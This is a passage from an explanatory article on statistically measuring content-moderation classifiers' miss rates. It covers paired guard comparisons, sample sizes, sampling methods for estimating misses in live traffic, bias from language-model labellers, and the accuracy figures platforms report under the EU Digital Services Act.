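| Qwen3Guard caught it | 1,010 | 34 |
| Qwen3Guard missed it | 12 | 44 |

If the guards were equally good, each of the 46 disagreements would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b and c as the two kinds of disagreement:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 12)² / 46 ≈ 10.5

For a single comparison, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here the p-value is about 0.001. Waibl and colleagues tested the ten pairs among the five best systems, so they required a p-value below 0.005, which this difference meets. It wouldn't be significant after a correction for all 276 pairs.

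Pairing the results makes the comparison more precise because hard items tend to be hard for both guards. Qwen3Guard's lead is 2.0 percentage points, with a paired 95% interval of 0.8 to 3.2. Without pairing, the interval would run from almost zero to 4.0.

The table also shows that PolyGuard-Qwen missed 44 of the 56 requests that Qwen3Guard missed, so running both guards would lower the miss rate only from Qwen3Guard's 5.1% to 4.0%.

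Different versions of McNemar's test can give different answers when the two guards disagree on only a few items. Suppose one guard alone catches seven items and the other alone catches one. The exact version gives a p-value of 0.070, which isn't significant. The "mid-p" version subtracts the probability of exactly this split and gives 0.039, which is significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The exact test was so cautious that it often missed real differences, while the mid-p test never exceeded its 5% limit on false findings. They recommend the mid-p test and advise against both the exact and "continuity-corrected" tests. Waibl and colleagues used the corrected version for this comparison, but the plain formula leads to the same conclusions for all their leading content moderation systems.

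A test on harmful items alone will favour whichever guard flags more. The tester should repeat the test on the harmless items, or first set both guards to the same false-alarm rate.

#### How many items it takes to tell 95% from 97%

Let d be the share of harmful items on which two guards disagree, and δ the difference in their recall. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of harmful items needed is about:

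n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

This is Miller's formula for paired comparisons, applied to results that are either right or wrong. For recalls of 95% and 97%, δ is 0.02:

| How the guards' misses overlap | Share of disagreements | Harmful items needed |
|---|---|---|
| The better guard catches everything the other does | 2% | about 385 |
| Partial overlap | 4% | about 780 |
| Independent misses | 7.7% | about 1,500 |

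Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard-Qwen disagreed on 4.2% of the harmful requests, so the middle row is probably the most realistic for two good guards. A Bonferroni correction multiplies the required sample sizes by about 1.7 for ten pairs of guards and by about 2.7 for 276 pairs. A benchmark with 100 items per category can't reliably detect a two-point difference within a category.

### What a report of a miss rate must state

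A reader can judge a reported miss rate only if the report gives:

- the number of harmful items and the number missed, as whole numbers, for each category
- where the items came from, and how many independent seeds they contain
- the policy and labelling rule, and the estimated share of wrong labels
- the guard's version and threshold, and how the tester counted missing answers
- the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, with its own counts
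- the confidence interval and the method used to calculate it
- how many guards, thresholds and prompts the tester tried, and whether the final items played any part in the choice

Few published reports give the numbers needed for this calculation. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

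A miss rate reported only as "0%" is especially hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without a denominator or a rounding rule, it may not even mean that there were no failures. For example, a guard that missed 14 of 2,995 items has a miss rate of 0.47%, which rounds to 0%. The upper limit on its true miss rate is about 0.7%, seven times the limit for a guard that missed none of the 2,995.

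The report must also make clear what counts as one item. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one harmful response. Those counts give an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts with a harmful response. We can't tell from them what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

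The interval applies only to items like those in the test, so it matters where the test items came from. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of those queries were probably harmless, so real harmful requests may be closer to the test prompts than the queries were. But a guard's miss rate on real harmful requests could still lie well outside the interval, however many test items the tester used.

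## Estimating misses in live traffic

Testers can count a guard's misses on a benchmark because every item is already labelled. In live traffic, the misses are unlabelled and mixed in with everything else the guard passed, which is why OpenAI couldn't measure recall when it tested its CSAM classifier on user uploads.

An operator doesn't have to find every miss to estimate recall, though. A labelled sample of passed items gives an estimate of the false omission rate, the share of passed items that are harmful, and recall follows from it:

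recall = confirmed catches / (confirmed catches + false omission rate × passed items)

Confirmed catches are flagged items that reviewers agree are harmful. If there are too many flags to check, the operator can estimate the number of confirmed catches by checking a random sample and multiplying its precision by the total number of flags.

### A filter with 95% accuracy

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) applied this calculation to a deliberately simple filter in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They used 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which annotators had judged toxic. The filter removed comments using a list of ten words that a small model had associated with toxicity.

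It removed 57,000 comments, and about 33,000 of those were toxic, a precision of 58%. Of the roughly 1,643,000 comments it left, 4.1% were toxic. Its recall was therefore:

33,000 / (33,000 + 0.041 × 1,643,000) ≈ 33%

The filter missed two thirds of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. A filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

Wei and colleagues call the 4.1% the "false negative rate". Most writers use that term for the miss rate, which was 67% here, so a reader who confuses the two would think the filter missed far less than it did.

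Because all the comments already had labels, the researchers could work out how many an operator would need to label to estimate the 4.1% from a sample. For a random sample to give a false omission rate p to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, the number of labels is about:

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

| False omission rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 860 |
| 4.1% | about 2,250 |
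| 1% | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | about 96,000 |

Even an estimate this precise leaves a wide range for recall. For the keyword filter, it would run from 28.9% to 37.9%.

### Stratified sampling

An operator can often get the same precision from fewer labels by first dividing the passed items into groups, or strata, that differ in how much harm they probably contain. A classifier can score the items for this purpose, and people then label a random sample from each group. If group h contains N_h of the N passed items, and the share of harmful items in its sample is p_h:

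false omission rate ≈ Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

The classifier only sorts items into groups, and people judge whether an item is harmful. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is approximately:

Σ (N_h / N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

Here n_h is the number of labels in group h. The most efficient plan makes n_h proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)). A group therefore gets more labels if it is larger, or if it has a mix of harmful and harmless items rather than nearly all harmless ones.

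The operator doesn't know p_h in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each group and using the results to allocate the remaining labels. They also recommend sorting the traffic by score and dividing it into groups of equal size. In their simulations, the savings over random sampling ranged from nothing to half of the labels, depending on the choices made.

They then tried the method on six Reddit forums to estimate the share of personal attacks that moderators had removed. They labelled 400 visible comments from each forum, 50 from each of eight groups. Estimated recall was about 10% on r/politics and 84% on r/legaladvice. Stratification would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, depending on the forum.

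These recall figures are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly identified attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice removed 7.65% of comments, many of them for being off topic. If only a fifth of the removed comments were personal attacks, recall on that subreddit would be about 50%. The published confidence interval, 81% to 86%, accounts for sampling error but not for removed comments that weren't attacks.

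### A million passed messages

Imagine a guard with 1,500 confirmed catches that has also passed a million messages. The operator splits the passed messages into 10,000 with high scores, just below the threshold, and 990,000 with low scores. People label 1,000 messages from each group:

| Passed messages | Number | Harmful in the sample | Estimated misses | Upper limit on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
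| High scores | 10,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 500 | about 650 |
| Low scores | 990,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 | about 2,970 |

Estimated recall is 1,500 / (1,500 + 500), or 75%. But by the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of the low-score group could still be harmful, which would be 2,970 messages. The low-score group alone could therefore bring recall down to:

1,500 / (1,500 + 500 + 2,970) ≈ 30%

The high-score group adds much less uncertainty to the recall estimate. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.8% to 6.5%, which would put recall between about 70% and 80% if the low-score group contained no harm.

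Because p_h is zero for the low-score group, the allocation formula would give that group no more labels and put them all on high-score messages, where the misses turned up. Wei and colleagues avoid this mistake by adding one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot sample. In the example, the formula would then give about 93% of the labels to the low-score group. If people labelled 10,000 low-score messages and still found no harm, the upper limit would fall to about 300 misses in that group, which would lower recall to about 65% at worst.

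Forming the groups with a different model from the guard also helps. The guard gives its most confident misses low scores, so grouping by those scores puts them among hundreds of thousands of harmless messages. A second model may score some of them high, which would put them in a smaller group where a sample is more likely to include them.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each passed item its own chance of selection, with higher chances for items that look more likely to be misses. The operator then corrects for this by giving the items different weights. Let qᵢ be the probability of selecting item i on each draw, and let zᵢ be 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With n draws from N passed items:

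false omission rate ≈ (1/n) Σ zᵢ × (1/N) / qᵢ

Under simple random sampling, every qᵢ is 1/N and the formula gives the share of harmful items in the sample. An item that is ten times as likely to be selected as under simple random sampling counts for a tenth as much.

The method works badly when harmful messages have very low chances of selection. Suppose the operator draws 2,000 of the million passed messages, and one of them is a harmful message that had a hundredth of the average chance of selection. That message has a weight of 100, so it adds 100/2,000, or five percentage points, to the estimated false omission rate, equivalent to 50,000 misses. More often, the sample will contain no such message and the estimate will be too low. No amount of sampling can reveal messages that have no chance of selection.

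Stratified importance sampling tries to limit these swings. The operator divides the items into groups, sets the number of labels for each, and uses importance sampling within each group. With qᵢ,ₕ as the chance of selecting item i on a draw from group h:

false omission rate ≈ Σₕ (N_h / N) × (1/n_h) Σᵢ zᵢ × (1/N_h) / qᵢ,ₕ

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested the method at Amazon on six data sets. Efficiency in the table compares each method's mean squared error with that of a random sample of the same size. A value of 2 means that random sampling would need roughly twice as many labels to do as well:

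| Data | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Stratified importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary data | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Credit defaults | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 750 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The combined method did best in four of these six comparisons. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better than random sampling. In the other two comparisons, importance sampling alone beat the combination, but the differences were well within the margin of error. But on another set of handwritten digits, with 80 labels, importance sampling alone had an efficiency of 3.4, compared with 2.2 for the combination.

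Adaptive importance sampling, which updates the selection chances as labels come in, did better than the combined method on MNIST. Its efficiency was 10.3 with 100 labels and 12.8 with 1,400, compared with 9.0 and 9.3 for the combined method. The adaptive method requires several rounds of labelling, which may be difficult for an operator who sends samples to an outside team in one batch.

None of the six data sets is described as moderation data, and the experiments estimated the rate of all errors, not only misses. The largest gains came on MNIST and the proprietary data, where errors were rarest (under 1%). This is encouraging because misses are also usually rare among passed items. However, the gains also depend on scores that indicate where the errors are, and a guard's scores do little to indicate where its confident misses are. An operator could estimate the gain by testing the methods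 on old traffic that people have already labelled.

### Weighting misses by views

So far every miss has counted equally, however many people saw it. A platform that wants to know what its users saw can instead measure prevalence by views:

prevalence by views = Σ (views of item i × zᵢ) / Σ (views of item i)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes this measurement every day. The company selects posts with probability roughly proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection, as in importance sampling. It gives posts without a risk score a typical one, so new content can still be selected.

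In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times, compared with sampling by views alone. But in a simulation, giving the score too much influence made the estimate less precise. With the score raised to the fourth power, 20% of the sampled posts were violations, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few heavily weighted posts dominated the result.

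Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each of these policy areas, which is enough to detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. The results correlated only weakly with user reports, so a platform that relied on reports could overlook a change in what people see.

Prevalence by views can fall because the guard improved, because fewer people posted harmful content, or because the recommendation system stopped promoting it, so it doesn't measure the guard's recall. To calculate recall by views, a platform would also need to know how many views the removed posts would have had, which it can only guess.

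### When a language model does the labelling

Few platforms could pay people to label 100,000 posts a day. Pinterest uses language models for labelling, which Dobi and colleagues say cuts the cost by more than 90% at comparable quality. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is also using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content.

A model's mistakes bias the estimate, and a larger sample doesn't help. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the labeller's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The measured prevalence is then:

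measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When harm is rare, false alarms distort a prevalence estimate far more than misses do. If 0.1% of views are of harmful content, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate will measure a prevalence of about 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. About half of the views it flags will be harmless.

If the operator knows r and f, solving for θ removes the bias. This is known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

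θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The false-alarm rate, f, is hard to estimate precisely enough. Even if the labeller makes no mistakes on 3,000 harmless items, f could still be 0.1%, which is as high as the true prevalence in the example. Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. It applies the correction when the estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias is large enough to look like a real trend.

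The same problem affects estimates of recall. In the example of a million passed messages, wrongly labelling one harmless message as harmful in the low-score sample would add 990 to the estimated number of misses and lower estimated recall from 75% to 50%. People can make this mistake too, so it is worth having several reviewers check any item labelled harmful in a large low-score group.

A labeller can also make the guard look better than it is. Suppose the labelling model recognises only half of the harmful messages that the guard missed, perhaps because both models misclassify the same slang. It would find 25 harmful messages in the high-score sample instead of 50, and the estimated recall would rise to 86%. The labeller might still have 90% recall on harmful content in general, so to correct the estimate, the operator needs the labeller's recall on messages that the guard passed.

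Pinterest accounts for this by having people check a random part of the same daily sample. Error rates from a separate test set can be very different from those in the daily sample. On one of Pinterest's test sets, a majority vote of three models had a false-alarm rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real cases of a harm that makes up 0.1% of views. The test set probably contains many more borderline posts than ordinary traffic does, so its false-alarm rate would be wrong to use in the correction.

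Recall also varied between models in the same test, from 14 points below the single human reviewer to 4 points above. A platform that changed its labelling model could therefore see its measured prevalence rise or fall even though nothing had changed for its users. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence and error rates confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the size of the bias in its figures.

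### Comparing what two detectors find

Capture–recapture estimates the number of misses without any sample of passed items. Biologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If 60% of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, the batch probably contains about 60% of all the fish.

An operator can do the same with two detectors that check the same messages. Suppose reviewers confirm 400 harmful messages found by detector A and 300 found by detector B, and 240 of these messages are on both lists. Detector B found 240 of A's 400, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the harmful messages, its 300 catches imply a total of:

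400 × 300 / 240 = 500

This would put detector A's recall at 80% and B's at 60%. Together the detectors found 460 different messages, so about 40 would have escaped both.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors miss messages independently. If they tend to miss the same messages, the estimated total is too low. For example, if another 200 harmful messages were in coded slang that neither detector recognizes, the operator would still see counts of 400, 300 and 240 and estimate a total of 500. The true total would be 700, and A's recall would be 57%, not 80%.

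Capture–recapture can severely underestimate misses when guards tend to miss the same requests. In the BELLS-O benchmark, Qwen3Guard caught 1,044 of the 1,100 harmful requests, PolyGuard-Qwen caught 1,022, and both caught 1,010. From these three counts, capture–recapture would estimate a total of 1,044 × 1,022 / 1,010, or about 1,056, which implies that less than one request escaped both guards. In fact, 44 did. The method would have put Qwen3Guard's miss rate at 1.2%, but the true rate was 5.1%.

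Two very different detectors, such as a guard and user reports, may have fewer misses in common than two similar guards. But users can't report a post that the guard has already removed, which reduces the overlap and makes the capture–recapture estimate too high. To avoid this, the operator would have to let a random sample of flagged posts through, which is hard to justify for serious harms. In most cases it is safer to treat the estimate from two similar guards as a minimum number of harmful items, and to label a sample of what both guards passed.

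### What platforms must report in the EU

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools, but it doesn't define accuracy.

Wei and colleagues argued that platforms could exploit this by choosing whichever measure looked best, and that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. In their view, precision reflects respect for freedom of expression, because each false alarm restricts lawful speech, and recall reflects protection from discrimination, because each miss can leave hateful content online. They also pointed out that the law doesn't specify which content to test, so a platform might measure recall over everything visible or only over posts that users have reported.

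Since July 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms to use a standard template with separate entries for accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how they calculated each one. Platforms must also give a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views.

The second question remains open. The regulation requires the three figures "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense for recall. A system has by definition caught everything it removed, so its recall on that content is 100%. The misses are in the content it left up. The regulation doesn't require a sample of that content, although it includes the false omission rate as an optional extra.

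The largest platforms must report every six months. The first standardised reports were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci collected the figures eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026).

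A reader can partly check such figures, because accuracy, precision and recall together determine how much of the test data was harmful. For each harmful item, there are 1 − recall misses and recall / precision − recall false alarms. Accuracy gives the total number of errors per item, so:

harmful share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures, on the assumption that all three come from the same data:

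| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook's systems miss almost half of the violating content, according to its reported recall, yet their accuracy rounds to 100%. Its figures at least imply a realistic mix of harmful and harmless posts.

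TikTok probably calculated its recall on content that somebody had already identified as a likely violation, because no ordinary stream of videos is 96% harmful. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, describes the same 93.8% as the share of violating content that TikTok's systems acted on without human review. If the violating content includes only what TikTok found, a harmful video that nobody noticed doesn't lower the figure, and the 93.8% would measure how much of TikTok's enforcement is automatic. Facebook's older claim was similar: of the hate speech it removed, it said it had found 97% before users reported it.

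YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. The figure may be this low because YouTube counted only removals that involved no human reviewer and compared them with all violations. If so, it is little help in estimating how many violations YouTube's classifiers detect and send to reviewers.

The Snapchat figures can't all come from the same data. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy must be at least about 90%, even if the system correctly passed no harmless items. The company may have averaged results from several systems or countries, and such averaging could also distort the implied shares for other platforms.

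These comparisons therefore can't show whether TikTok detects more harm than Facebook. Facebook's 52% could even come from the more accurate test. The law also requires platforms to break the figures down by language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages.

A more useful template would include each platform's number of confirmed catches, the number of items its systems passed, the size of a random sample of those passed items, and the number of harmful items in the sample. Anyone could then estimate recall with a confidence interval. For a stratified sample, the platform would report the last three numbers for each group.
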